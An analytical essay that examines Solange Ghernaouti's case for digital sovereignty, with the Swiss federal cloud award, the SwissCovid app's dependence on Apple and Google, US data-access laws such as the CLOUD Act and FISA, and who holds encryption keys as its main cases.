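# Solange Ghernaouti on digital sovereignty and Swiss and European dependence on foreign technology

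## Who is Solange Ghernaouti, and what is the Swiss dispute about?

Solange Ghernaouti is a professor at the University of Lausanne who works on cybersecurity. She was born in Algeria in 1958 and holds Swiss and French citizenship. In French-language media she argues that Switzerland and the rest of Europe have given up control of essential digital systems by buying them from American and Chinese companies. This control is usually called digital sovereignty, which is roughly a state's ability to control and act on the digital systems and data it needs for its tasks. The Swiss dispute is about the federal government's decision in 2021 to choose four American companies and one Chinese company, and no Swiss or European one, to supply it with cloud computing.

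### Career and outlets

Ghernaouti took her doctorate in computer science in Paris in 1986. A year later she became the first woman professor at HEC Lausanne, the university's business faculty. Her early books are engineering texts on local networks, telecommunications and client-server systems. She later wrote about cybercrime and power. Her article *Menaces, conflits dans le cyberespace et cyberpouvoir* (2011), published in a journal for corporate security directors, has "cyberpower" in its title. A book called *Cyberpower* followed in 2013, and her study of cybercrime reached a second edition in 2017. She also maintains a practical manual, *Cybersécurité* (2022), now in its seventh edition, on risk analysis, governance and daily security management. She helped found a Lausanne programme that combined law, criminology and information security. Still, her training covers the technical steps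 of her argument better than the legal and economic ones.

She has blogged on the website of *Le Temps*, a Swiss daily, since 2018. A June 2020 post about SwissCovid, the national contact-tracing app, is titled "SwissCovid ou GAFAMCovid ?", a play on GAFAM, the French acronym for Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. She appears regularly on RTS, the French-language public broadcaster, and on French and Belgian radio.

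She is an adviser as well as an academic. She created and heads the Swiss Cybersecurity Advisory and Research Group and works with United Nations bodies, European institutions, governments and private companies. From 2012 to 2017 she was a reserve lieutenant-colonel in the French gendarmerie, and she has attended a course at France's institute for national defence studies. This background gives her commentary some practical grounding. It also places her near French defence circles, where strategic autonomy (the capacity to make and carry out decisions without another power's consent) is a long-standing theme. Like anyone who advises on security, she has professional reasons to dwell on what can go wrong.

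The longest freely accessible statement of Ghernaouti's case is an interview dated 7 March 2022, *Cybersecurity and data sovereignty* (2022), on the blog of Infomaniak. Infomaniak has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a Swiss cloud provider that competes with the firms she criticises. The company calls itself there a "whistle-blower" in the affair of the federal cloud contract, and it had wanted a share of that contract. In *Switzerland abandoning the notion of digital sovereignty* (2021), a protest against the award, Infomaniak counts itself among the interested local firms that the bidding process squeezed out.

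In 2022 she was asked what should happen "to benefit local firms and citizens", a question a local firm would ask. She never recommends Infomaniak by name in her answers, and the text mentions no payment. But she does urge public buyers to give work to local suppliers, and Infomaniak is one. This is a good reason to check the facts of the tender elsewhere where possible, though not to dismiss her reasoning.

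### What a public cloud is

A cloud customer rents computing power, storage or software over a network instead of buying and maintaining machines. In *Considérations technologiques* (2025), the Swiss federal cybersecurity office treats this as a form of outsourcing and plays down the idea that it is a new paradigm. In a public cloud, many customers share the provider's infrastructure, and each manages its rented part through an interface accessible from the internet. A private cloud serves a restricted group, generally on dedicated hardware, and outsiders cannot access its management interface. In both cases, the office notes, the customer gives up at least some physical control over its data.

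The service is built in layers, starting with the chips. The data centre comes next, with its servers, power and cooling, followed by the operating software that divides the machines among customers and lets the provider administer them. Applications such as e-mail or a tax register run on top of that software and hold the data.

The contract determines how much of the hardware and software the provider runs. Under "infrastructure as a service", the provider supplies computing power, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own servers, databases and applications. Under "platform as a service", the provider also manages the environment in which applications run. Under "software as a service", such as Microsoft 365, the provider runs the applications too.

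Foreign control is possible at any of these levels. A government can refuse export licences for chips. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, and the maker of the operating software can stop sending security updates. An application vendor can change its prices or terms. Whoever holds the decryption keys can read the data. The Office fédéral de la cybersécurité notes that the cloud service normally manages the keys, since products that leave encryption to the customer are rare. A court may also order a provider to hand over data, hence the concern about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law that covers data held abroad.

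"Swiss cloud" can mean several things. A data centre in Zurich has its machines in Switzerland, but their owner may be foreign or subject to foreign courts, and the software may have been written abroad. Even a Swiss company buys its processors from abroad.

### The Public Clouds Confederation award

On 7 December 2020 the Federal Office for Buildings and Logistics, a purchasing office of the Swiss federal state (the Confederation), invited bids under the title "Public Clouds Confédération". The Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3238/2021* (2021) gives the terms as five suppliers, five years and a maximum total of 110 million Swiss francs. The suppliers receive framework agreements, and the government buys a service only when a federal office needs one, holds a small competition among them and places an order.

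On 24 June 2021 the purchasing office disclosed that the winners were Amazon Web Services, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Alibaba. The main official reason was price. Infomaniak, quoting *Le Temps*, says the government cited a "very attractive price proposition" and that data-centre location counted for 10% of the score.

No Swiss firm won the tender. According to Infomaniak, bidders had to offer more than 24 of 32 listed services and run data centres on at least three continents, and they had about two months to prepare their bids. The three-continent requirement alone would have ruled out almost any local company. Other complaints in Infomaniak's protest are weaker. It says the tender shut out local firms by not requiring a presence in Switzerland, but the lack of such a rule bars nobody. It also says none of the winners favours open source, but IBM has owned Red Hat, one of the largest open-source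 software companies, since 2019.

Google, a losing bidder, appealed on 13 July 2021. It had scored zero on data-centre locations in Switzerland. The purchasing office awarded points on this criterion only for public plans for georedundancy, which means running a service from sites far enough apart that one disaster cannot disable them all. In October 2021, after a summary examination, the Federal Administrative Court found the appeal manifestly unfounded and let the government sign. Google later withdrew the appeal. The case was about how the office had scored a bid, so it did not settle whether a state should buy from foreign clouds at all.

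Other critics were asking the same thing. In Infomaniak's protest, Jean-Henry Morin of the University of Geneva called the specifications "seemingly designed to exclude any Swiss provider". François Charlet, a specialist in technology law, compared the award to the purchase of American F-35A fighter jets, saying that in both cases the government had considered technical and economic criteria but not geopolitics and security. Both critics spoke through Infomaniak, which had an interest in the matter, but the data protection commissioner, Adrian Lobsiger, raised concerns separately from the company. Swissinfo's *Security concerns haunt Swiss government cloud data plans* reports that the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* uncovered documents setting out his concerns during the tender. He had also said publicly that the government had not properly addressed some of them. In the Infomaniak interview,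 Ghernaouti asked whether the tender's requirements were proportionate to real needs and who had approved them.

The government still signed contracts with all five companies in 2022, under identical framework conditions. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss government finalises cloud contracts with five tech firms*, the government said that the clouds would hold public information "not in need of particular protection", and that each department would first have to justify the move and check that it was lawful. The government also held off using the services until a federal court ruled on a citizen's complaint about entrusting national data to foreign operators.

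That pause is over, and *Public Clouds Bund*, the Federal Chancellery's page on the project, lists all five companies as available to the whole federal administration through the federal IT office. A 2026 notice on TED, the European Union's journal of public tenders, is for advisers on cloud services, with five of its lots matched to the five winners.

Publishing the contracts took longer. In March 2025 the Federal Chancellery decided to release a redacted version of the Amazon agreement. Amazon objected, but said it had missed the deadline for requesting mediation because of internal delivery problems, according to a July 2025 order of the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025). On 21 October 2025 the Chancellery published the other four contracts, with trade secrets and personal data blacked out. It lists the Amazon case as still pending.

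On 20 October 2026 the federal IT office opened the tender for a much larger purchase, a "Swiss Government Cloud" worth up to seven billion francs over 14 years, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund schreibt Swiss Government Cloud für bis zu 7 Milliarden aus* (2026). The official announcement, the Bundesrat's *Swiss Government Cloud* (2026), divides the cloud into three tiers and reserves two contracts in the first for suppliers that operate globally. The objections of 2021 were repeated the same day, when the Swiss digital-rights group Digitale Gesellschaft warned in *Daten und Geld des Bundes drohen wieder an die US-Hyperscaler zu gehen* (2026) that high revenue thresholds for bidders again favour the American hyperscalers, the few very large cloud providers.

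Ghernaouti credits the 2021 award with reviving Swiss interest in the subject. *Souveraineté numérique de la Suisse* (2025), a report to parliament by the Conseil fédéral (the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government), traces the concept's rise in politics to a December 2020 study in which the federal IT steering unit concluded that the country did not need its own "Swiss Cloud". The study, hosted by the Chancellerie fédérale (the Federal Chancellery), discusses dependence on cloud suppliers in a chapter headed "Controversies and 'misunderstandings'". Both accounts can be true, since officials were already working on the question in 2020 and the award, which included Alibaba, then prompted public debate.

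### Three definitions of digital sovereignty

Part of the disagreement is about what "sovereignty" covers. Ghernaouti gives no formal definition in the Infomaniak interview, but she uses the term in two connected ways. The first is control of infrastructure. She argues that a country becomes dependent and suffers "the loss of control of your own digital territories" when operators from a superpower run the systems it needs for its stability and economy. The second is legal, as she also describes sovereignty as "the ability to ensure compliance with laws in a given space". Her notion covers the economy and citizens' rights as well as the work of government offices.

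The Federal Council's definition, adopted in November 2025, is deliberately narrower. It defines digital sovereignty as the state having the control and capacity to act in digital space that it needs to carry out public tasks. Companies and private citizens are not its main concern. To apply the definition, officials first ask whether a public task is involved and whether it relies on a digital resource. If so, they decide how much control is necessary by weighing how important the task is, how important the resource is to it, and the costs against the benefits. Airspace surveillance, which is impossible without digital infrastructure, ranks differently from software that records working hours.

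On the report's scale, a state is self-sufficient in infrastructure only if its own staff build and operate the hardware and software in Switzerland. It is totally dependent if a provider based abroad runs the infrastructure on third-party hardware and software, the state cannot check the agreed security measures, and it cannot change provider when it needs to. Total dependence requires all of these conditions, so a state that uses a foreign supplier it can audit and replace falls somewhere in between.

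A third definition comes from a 2023 study by University of Geneva researchers for the conference of digital ministers of Switzerland's French- and Italian-speaking cantons. As the Conseil fédéral quotes it, digital sovereignty is the authorities' capacity to maintain their strategic autonomy by using and controlling for themselves the digital goods and services that affect the economy, society and democracy. As in the federal version, the authorities must have control, but over a much wider range of things. Under this definition, most Swiss companies' dependence on a foreign platform could count as a loss of sovereignty even if every government office kept working normally.

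The cloud award looks different under each definition. By the Federal Council's test it looks like a modest risk, provided the restriction to unprotected public information holds, because departments can choose among five suppliers and must justify each use. It would become a concern under that test if a critical task came to depend on one supplier with no practical way to leave. Under the Geneva definition, what matters is whether the authorities could keep using and controlling the services if Washington or Beijing objected, and a choice of five suppliers is of limited help when four are American. For Ghernaouti, the problem starts with the choice of supplier, because a country that builds on foreign cloud platforms has already put its independence in doubt, whatever data it stores there first.

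## Why does she say that foreign platforms cost a country its independence?

In the Infomaniak interview, Ghernaouti argues that a large cloud provider is so much more powerful than its customers that they have to follow its rules, a condition she calls "digital supervision". She then uses arguments about economics and espionage to reach a political conclusion, that the state loses the ability to enforce its own laws.

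Economic dependence begins with the contract, in which customers have to accept general terms that let the provider collect their data and metadata (records of use, such as who logged in and when). The provider uses this material to gain an edge over competitors and to offer more services, including AI. Customers buy more of those services and become more dependent, which Ghernaouti calls a vicious circle. She also says big providers can afford to cut prices to win a tender and raise them once the customer has settled in, citing Microsoft's Office 365. The first offer may also leave out migration costs and security services that later prove essential. By then, she argues, moving elsewhere is too expensive or technically too hard, and the customer can barely check what happens to its data.

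In her view, the same imbalance makes economic intelligence, spying and surveillance easier, which weakens a country in diplomacy and military affairs as well as in business.

She concludes that "technological sovereignty conditions all other forms of sovereignty". A government that does not control its digital systems cannot enforce its laws in them. Its spending on foreign platforms also strengthens foreign companies that hire specialists trained in Swiss schools, when the same money could have kept those skills in local firms.

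Some of these steps are stronger than others. The economic ones have little to do with nationality, since a Swiss company with closed software and captive customers could also raise its prices. The Office 365 case is evidence that Microsoft can raise prices, but not that it set a low initial price to draw customers in. Nationality matters a great deal for espionage, because a foreign government needs some power over the provider, and its data access laws may give it that power.

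Ghernaouti's political conclusion is the least well supported. She cites the fines that European authorities have imposed on Google, Facebook and Amazon as a reason to question those companies' practices, but the fines also show that governments can still apply their laws to companies they do not control. The five federal cloud contracts have identical framework conditions, which suggests that a large public buyer can set some of the rules instead of simply accepting the standard terms.

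### How lock-in works

Much of the argument depends on lock-in, which occurs when leaving a supplier would cost a customer more than they would gain. If customers could leave easily, they would respond to a price rise by switching suppliers. The following example uses invented figures to show how a customer can overpay and still be right to stay.

| | Local supplier | Foreign supplier |
|---|---|---|
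| Years 1 to 3 | 80 a year | 60 a year |
| Years 4 to 10 | 80 a year | 100 a year |
| Ten-year total | 800 | 880 |

Leaving the foreign supplier costs a further 150 for moving data, rebuilding applications and retraining staff. After three years the customer has saved 60, and the foreign supplier raises its price. Staying for the remaining seven years would cost 700, while switching to the local supplier would cost 710, made up of the 150 for leaving and 80 a year. The customer stays, although using the local supplier for all ten years would have been cheaper by 80.

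The cost of leaving also limits what the foreign supplier can charge. With seven years to go, moving would be cheaper at any price above about 101.4 a year (80, plus 150 spread over seven years), so the supplier in this example could not raise prices "at will", as Ghernaouti says suppliers can. Leaving would also pay if the exit cost fell from 150 to below 140. Contract terms can reduce that cost, and Fischer and Tistounet (2025), in *Dépendance vis-à-vis des géants du cloud*, advise Swiss companies to negotiate clauses on reversibility and help with the transition before they need them.

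The example leaves out discounting, in which money spent later counts for less than the same sum spent today. Discounting favours the foreign offer because its savings come first, but the rate would have to reach about 20% a year to cancel the local supplier's advantage. Discounting also makes leaving less attractive, since the customer pays the 150 at once and recovers it slowly.

Quality and security could matter more than the difference in price. If the foreign service were worth an extra 8 a year to the customer, the two offers would be equally good value over the decade. One serious breach at a weaker supplier could also cost more than that difference. The example also assumes that the local supplier never raises its own price, which favors the local supplier.

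Ghernaouti goes further and calls cloud choices "actually irreversible", because going back would be too costly or too difficult. If she means this literally, known migrations contradict it. Ibrahim writes in *Can Switzerland live without Big Tech?* that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved much of its administration to open-source software. In *Application de la doctrine Cloud au centre de l'État*, the French deputy Philippe Latombe pointed out to his government that a German administration, probably the same one, had replaced Microsoft's Exchange and Outlook with open-source e-mail. But these migrations involved office software and e-mail, and an organisation that has built its own applications around one provider's cloud tools may have a harder time.

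Pascal Stöckli, co-founder of a Swiss network that promotes sovereign alternatives, told Swissinfo journalist Ibrahim that an organisation can take two to seven years to leave foreign platforms. Ibrahim and a colleague also tried to give up the big American services themselves. The colleague found that his access to his bank, health insurer and public transport depended on his Gmail address. Ibrahim's new phone, which lacked Apple's and Google's services, could not make convenient mobile payments, and she had to use text-message codes, which are less secure than the passkeys she had used before.

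Dependence on foreign platforms is therefore better described as slow and expensive to reverse than as irreversible. For a government, the delay may matter more than the money, since an exit that takes five years is of little use if a supplier withdraws or a foreign state applies pressure next month.

### SwissCovid and the Apple-Google interface

The SwissCovid app, which the federal government launched in June 2020, is a useful technical test of the argument. Swiss researchers led the design, but two American companies ended up controlling the app's core.

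The app had to work out which phones had been near one another without recording where their owners had gone. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux (2022) describe how it did this in *SwissCovid in the Perspective of Its Goals*. Each phone picked a new random key every day. It used the key and the time to compute identifiers, which it broadcast over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and replaced about every 15 minutes. With each identifier, it sent its signal strength in encrypted form. Every three to five minutes, it listened for a few seconds and stored the identifiers of nearby phones for 14 days.

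A user who tested positive received a 12-digit code from the health authorities and could then upload the daily keys from the contagious period to a server. Other phones downloaded these keys every few hours, recomputed the identifiers and checked them against those they had stored. For each match, the phone compared the strength of the signal when sent and when received. A small loss suggested that the two phones had been close. Time in close contact counted in full, time at a middle distance counted half, and time further away did not count. If the total exceeded 15 minutes, the app alerted its user. For example, ten minutes of close contact and twelve at a middle distance counted as 16 minutes and triggered an alert.

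Apple and Google had built the keys, the Bluetooth exchange and the matching into their phone software, behind an interface called Google and Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN). The Swiss app mainly passed information between GAEN, the user and the servers.

SwissCovid relied on GAEN because Apple and Google decide what an app may do on their phones. Normally an app could use Bluetooth continuously only if it stayed open on the screen, which drained the battery. Carmela Troncoso, one of the designers, explains in Swisstech's *SwissCovid Keeps Your Secrets* that Apple had to change its operating system so that the app could receive signals in the background. The two companies' phones also had to be able to exchange signals. According to *The SwissCovid App*, by C4DT, a digital-trust centre at the federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), the researchers lobbied both companies to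 adopt their protocol. Apple and Google agreed, but they gave health apps access only to GAEN, not to Bluetooth directly.

This affected both Swiss law and who could use the app. An early version had run without GAEN, even on phones stripped of Google's software. The final version did not work on those phones or on recent Chinese models, which lacked GAEN because of American trade restrictions. American policy towards China therefore helped determine which Swiss residents could use a Swiss public-health app.

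Parliament had also required, in the law on epidemics, that the source code of every component be public and verifiable, and GAEN's was not. Days later the government issued an ordinance that left GAEN off the list of components, described it as an interface of the operating system and exempted it from the requirement. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux accept that this respected the letter of the law, but say it twisted the spirit and that Parliament "has been deceived". They infer deception from the fact that officials drafted both texts at the same time, which is weak evidence of intent. The exemption is better evidence than anything in Ghernaouti's interview for her claim that foreign platforms reduce a country's political independence, because the government adapted its rules to what two suppliers would accept.

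Apple and Google also kept control after the launch. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux reported in *Lessons from SwissCovid* (2020) that the companies could update GAEN as they wished, and that Apple had decided to send users a weekly notice that could conflict with the app's own messages. The researchers called the reliance on GAEN "a clear abandonment of sovereignty", though in their earlier *Analysis of SwissCovid* (2020) they had granted that handing the core to Apple and Google had apparent security benefits.

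Ghernaouti's own objection is that users cannot build confidence in a system whose central code no independent body can evaluate, and can only trust two private American companies. She and Cellier make this argument in *SwissCovid, un dispositif médical ?* (2021), a legal article on whether the app met the rules for medical devices, which cites her June 2020 blog post on this point. They also object that the system's use of an Amazon server outside Switzerland made it harder to judge whether someone could identify users.

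The national cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2020), conceded in its reply to Vaudenay and Vuagnoux that GAEN was not open source and that it had not tested GAEN thoroughly. It said the companies had kept to the Swiss design, and that it had compared the app's behaviour with and without GAEN and found no harm to privacy. The engineering firm Zühlke made a narrower defence in its *SwissCovid FAQ*, saying that the code of the app and its server was public and anyone could check it for flaws.

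Both replies may be right, but they concern privacy and the Swiss part of the code, and neither gives the government any say over the next update. Still, the loss of control was limited, because the app was voluntary and the government could have switched it off. A small group of researchers had also persuaded two of the world's largest companies to build on its design, a kind of influence that the word "dependence" leaves out.

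### From the cloud to AI

In October 2023 Ghernaouti applied the same reasoning to AI in an online talk for a French cybersecurity series. In her slides, *Cybersécurité & Intelligence artificielle*, she asks who really controls cybersecurity, and splits the question into who commands the striking power of computation and who controls data collection. Under the heading of a break in civilisation, she lists "colonialisme numérique" (digital colonialism) and "technoféodalisme" (technofeudalism).

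The slides do not define these terms. The fullest account of what she meant is in Veron (2023), *Compte-rendu du « Lundi de la cybersécurité » n°62*, which is a student's summary, not a transcript. In Veron's account, Ghernaouti described how a decentralised network had come under the control of a few dominant companies, often foreign. The comparison with colonialism refers to the submission and dependence that follow. Customers pay rent to access their own data, at prices the provider sets, and "technofeudalism" presumably refers to something like this. The leading companies' head start in collecting data also helps them develop AI. She added that these companies shape young people's habits early by giving schools and universities free equipment and services.

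Rent is a fair description of lock-in. The colonial comparison is weaker, because a company that signs a cloud contract has chosen to do so, even if it had few good alternatives. The talk adds to the 2022 argument by treating computing power as a separate source of control. A country could keep all its data at home and still lack the chips to train a leading AI model.

In December 2026, most AI models and chips come from abroad. The strongest publicly available models are American, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, are Chinese. Swiss and European models exist but are not among the strongest. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips for advanced AI, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Europe therefore supplies one important part of the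 production chain.

Open-weight models also weaken the rent argument. Once a Swiss office has downloaded a Chinese model, the developer cannot raise its price or switch it off. But the office still needs foreign chips to run it and has no guarantee that the developer will release a better version.

### How dependent is Switzerland?

Ibrahim reports that American providers account for 78% of the cloud services used in Switzerland, and that up to 80% of listed Swiss companies in critical sectors such as energy and healthcare depend on American technology. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a power company that only sends its e-mail through Microsoft would presumably count the same as one that runs its grid on Amazon's servers. Ibrahim also cites the Swiss magazine *Republik* for the claim that customs, healthcare and parts of the public administration already run on the large companies'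 clouds.

In 2023 Switzerland paid the United States 49 billion francs for software licences and IT services and received 28 billion, according to World Radio Switzerland's *This country too dependent on US tech*. Matthias Stürmer, a professor at Bern University of Applied Sciences who founded a network for digital sovereignty, argues in the article that billions of this could go to European suppliers instead. The Public Clouds Confederation contract allows an average of at most 22 million francs a year, less than a thousandth of that 49 billion, so cancelling it would hardly change the country's position.

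However, a trade deficit is not the same as dependence, because Switzerland also buys many things from abroad that it could easily get from another supplier.

Figures for Europe support the same conclusion. In *Data centers en France*, Kloetzli (2026) cites a European Commission report forecasting that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will run 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. *Souveraineté technologique et cyber* (Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie, 2026) puts the same three companies' share of the European cloud market at two-thirds, but its source is a 2023 market report whose 65% figure appears to describe worldwide spending.

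Market shares like these do not show which services a country could replace. Langlois-Berthelot and Gaie mainly distinguish between acceptable and critical dependence. A dependence is acceptable to them if the customer controls it, has several suppliers or can easily find a substitute, and critical if an essential function has no credible alternative. They add that critical dependence is often hidden in the software that administers and updates other systems. In 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, including some in European airports and hospitals. Ghernaouti's argument is much stronger for this kind of software than for a rented server that a customer could replace within weeks.

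### The security case for large providers

The main objection to Ghernaouti's argument is that large providers may be better at the job. Fischer and Tistounet, two lawyers at the Swiss firm Lenz & Staehelin, accept that these providers have more staff and better technology than a company's own IT department, which improves security and availability. Customers also save on equipment and pay only for what they use. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, told an inquiry of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, that Microsoft had made concrete commitments on continuity of service and data protection. She testified under oath, but her company has a large commercial interest in the matter.

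Ghernaouti's evidence against the tech giants' security is mixed. The flaws she cites in Microsoft products do count against Microsoft. She also cites Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 that affected services at Amazon, Google and IBM. But it was in a widely used open-source component, so a small Swiss provider using that component would have had the same flaw and probably fewer engineers to fix it.

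Her stronger point is that an incident at one of these companies can affect all its customers at once, including public authorities. On 20 October 2025, a failure at an Amazon data centre in the United States took banking sites offline, stopped electric cars from charging and cut off video meetings. A large provider may fail less often than a small one but do more damage when it does, because many organisations lose service at the same time and cannot cover for one another. Fischer and Tistounet recommend spreading services over several clouds, but admit that this helps only to a limited extent while a few American companies dominate the market.

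Amazon's outage and CrowdStrike's faulty update were accidents, and a European company of the same size could have had similar ones. They are reasons to use more than one supplier, whatever the suppliers' nationality. A hospital that moved everything from Amazon to a single Swiss provider would have less to fear from the US government, but it would still lose its systems if that provider failed.

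## Does keeping data on Swiss servers solve the problem?

Ghernaouti says it does not. In the Infomaniak interview, she says that the nationality of the service provider and of the software developer matters even more than where the servers are. She argues that American law gives the authorities access to data "captured anywhere in the world", so companies that advertise Swiss hosting create "an unfounded feeling of security". In her view, buying an American or Chinese platform through a Swiss partner does not solve the problem either.

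Data localisation, or keeping data on servers inside a given territory, gives a state some control. Swiss police, unlike foreign police, can enter a Zurich data centre and seize a machine. Benhamou, Bernard and Durand explain in *Digital Sovereignty in Switzerland* (2023) that a state can have exclusive authority over hardware on its soil, but only limited authority over software and data. They judge control by the location of the data, access to it and the provider's ties to a state, and localisation determines only the first of these.

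### What American law allows

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over a warrant that American investigators served on Microsoft in 2013 for e-mails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to comply, arguing that the warrant did not apply abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress passed the act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled. Under the act, a provider must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored.

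According to *Cloud Usage And Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a briefing for public authorities by the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer, the law covers companies that offer communication or remote computing services and have their headquarters, a branch or just customers in the United States. Control can be legal or practical, so an American parent company could have control of its Swiss subsidiary's files if it has a right to demand them or if its engineers can log in and copy them.

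Investigators have to serve the provider with a warrant, a court order or a subpoena, because the Act does not let them into the provider's systems. To obtain the content of files and messages, they generally need a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause of a crime. A subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance, is enough for basic subscriber details. The Act's stated purpose is to fight serious crimes such as terrorism, as Bär & Karrer emphasise, but American judges can also issue these warrants for lesser federal crimes.

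Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask the court to change or cancel an order that would make it break another country's law, but only if that country has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. This safeguard, which Bär & Karrer consider important, is therefore weaker for Swiss data than they suggest. Britain and Australia were the first to sign an agreement, and the briefing mentions none with Switzerland. Without one, a provider can still ask the judge to weigh Swiss law against American interests under older case law, but it may lose. It can normally warn the customer unless a court temporarily forbids this.

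The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs surveillance for intelligence rather than criminal prosecution. Under the original 1978 law, which Ghernaouti cites, the government generally has to show a special court that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets and handling the data, and the court approved them for up to a year. The government could then direct American providers to help collect foreigners' communications without a court order for each person.

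Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but orders already issued under it allow agencies to keep collecting data until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). In November the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees were trying to renew the section before the new Congress sits, and Baratta reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) that the section's supporters wanted to use the annual defence bill. Opponents want to require a warrant for searches of the collected data about Americans, which would do little for a Swiss patient. If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate order for each target.

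The third law Ghernaouti cites, the PATRIOT Act of 2001, has partly expired. Its best-known power, section 215, let the FBI obtain secret court orders for almost any business record. It lapsed in March 2020, except for investigations already under way. But most of the Act is permanent. The FBI can still obtain subscriber and billing records from communications companies without going to court, by sending them "national security letters", which the Act made easier to use. It cannot use the letters to read messages.

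### Nationality is only a rough guide

Ghernaouti's emphasis on nationality fits the big American providers, but whether the CLOUD Act applies depends on jurisdiction and control, so a Swiss company with a branch in New York could also receive an order. Bär & Karrer describe a Canadian case in which an Ontario court, in September 2025, upheld an order requiring the French cloud company OVHcloud to give Canadian police customer data stored in Europe. The company's Canadian subsidiary was enough to give it a "virtual presence" in the country.

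She also generalises too much about software makers. A company that has sold a licence and cannot access the customer's system has no customer data to hand over. Its nationality still matters because it supplies the updates and could in principle hide a back door in them, but that is a different risk from a court order.

Although she also criticises Chinese platforms, she names only American laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies need data. Neither law is clear on whether it covers data that a foreign subsidiary stores abroad. But a Chinese parent company ordered to retrieve such data could not challenge the order in an independent court. This matters for Switzerland because Alibaba holds one of the five federal cloud contracts.

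### How often does it happen?

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. There is therefore little dispute that such disclosure is legally possible, though the published figures suggest it is rare.

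Bär & Karrer take their figures from the companies' own reports. In the first half of 2025, less than 0.7% of the requests Microsoft received from law enforcement worldwide concerned business customers. In five cases, it gave American authorities foreign business customers' content stored outside the United States. Only one of these customers was in the EU, and it was a contractor for the US government. Microsoft says that since the CLOUD Act took effect, such disclosures to US law enforcement have amounted to 0.008% of all requests, and none has involved a public body. Amazon says it has never disclosed data from business or government customers outside the United States in response to a CLOUD Act order.

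The 0.008% figure is misleadingly low because nearly all requests concern private users. If business customers account for at most 0.7% of requests, then at least about 1% of the requests involving a business led to the disclosure of foreign business content. That is still low. More importantly, the figures cover requests from police and prosecutors but not secret intelligence collection. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, argues that American intelligence services would be more interested in payment or telecommunications data than in health records. This is plausible for most patients, but less so for senior politicians such as a foreign minister.

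### One hospital, three suppliers

The table uses the example of a hospital whose patient records are all stored in Zurich, on the assumption that the supplier can read the data and that neither Swiss company has a foreign branch.

| Supplier | Whom can a court compel? | Who can read the records? | Who can cut the service off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss subsidiary of an American provider | The subsidiary in Switzerland, and the parent in the US if it controls the data | The subsidiary's staff, and the parent's if they have access | The subsidiary or its parent, including under US sanctions |
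| Swiss company running American software on its own machines | The Swiss company in Switzerland, and the software maker in the US if it has access | The Swiss company's staff, and the maker's during remote support | The Swiss company at once, and the maker by ending licences or updates |
| Swiss company running its own software | The Swiss company in Switzerland | The Swiss company's staff | The Swiss company |

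Much of the protection depends on what a Swiss company that "resells" American software does. If it sells subscriptions to the American company's own cloud, the hospital is in the position described in the first row, and Ghernaouti's warning about intermediaries is right. If it installs the software on its own machines and gives the maker no access, the maker has little data that the CLOUD Act could force it to hand over. The hospital still needs licences and security updates from America.

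A wholly Swiss supplier is the safest of the three from American orders, but American prosecutors can still ask Switzerland for legal assistance, and a Swiss authority then decides under Swiss law. Bär & Karrer add that a foreign subcontractor, a night-time support desk or an emergency backup site abroad can also expose the data to foreign orders. The supplier's own software will almost certainly contain open-source components, many of them hosted on American platforms that must obey US sanctions. In October 2024 the Linux project removed eleven Russian developers from their roles for compliance reasons. A small supplier may also go bankrupt, which would cut the hospital off.

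Keeping data on Swiss servers helps least when access to foreign technology is cut off. The Federal Council warned in its 2025 report that states increasingly use access to technologies they dominate to exert pressure. If an American parent company disables the administration software that doctors use, the records may still be on a disk in Zurich, but the doctors cannot open them.

### Who holds the keys?

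Ghernaouti says that encryption does not protect data from "the decryption capabilities of those who control the infrastructures". This is true when the provider holds the keys. The provider encrypts the disks and decrypts the records whenever an authorised user logs in. This keeps the records unreadable to someone who steals a disk, but the provider can still decrypt them and hand them over if it receives a warrant.

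If the hospital encrypts the records before uploading them and keeps the keys itself, the provider can give a court only unreadable data. Her statement is too broad for this case, provided the encryption is sound. Some services let customers manage keys inside the provider's system, which is safer only if the provider cannot use the keys.

Customer-held keys work well for backups and archives but are much harder to use with a live records system, because a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. If a doctor asks for every patient with a potassium level above 5.5, the server has to compare the numbers, and properly encrypted values do not show which is larger. Either the hospital downloads the records and searches them itself, or the server gets the key and holds readable data in its memory, where the operator could copy it.

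In a master's thesis, Remund (2023) proposes confidential computing, in which the processor handles data inside an isolated enclave meant to keep the cloud operator out. The hospital then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually American, and researchers have broken several such enclaves. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stays encrypted, but it is far too slow to run a hospital's records. None of these methods prevents the hospital from being cut off from its data, and a key is useless without the data it unlocks, so the hospital would also need a copy elsewhere.

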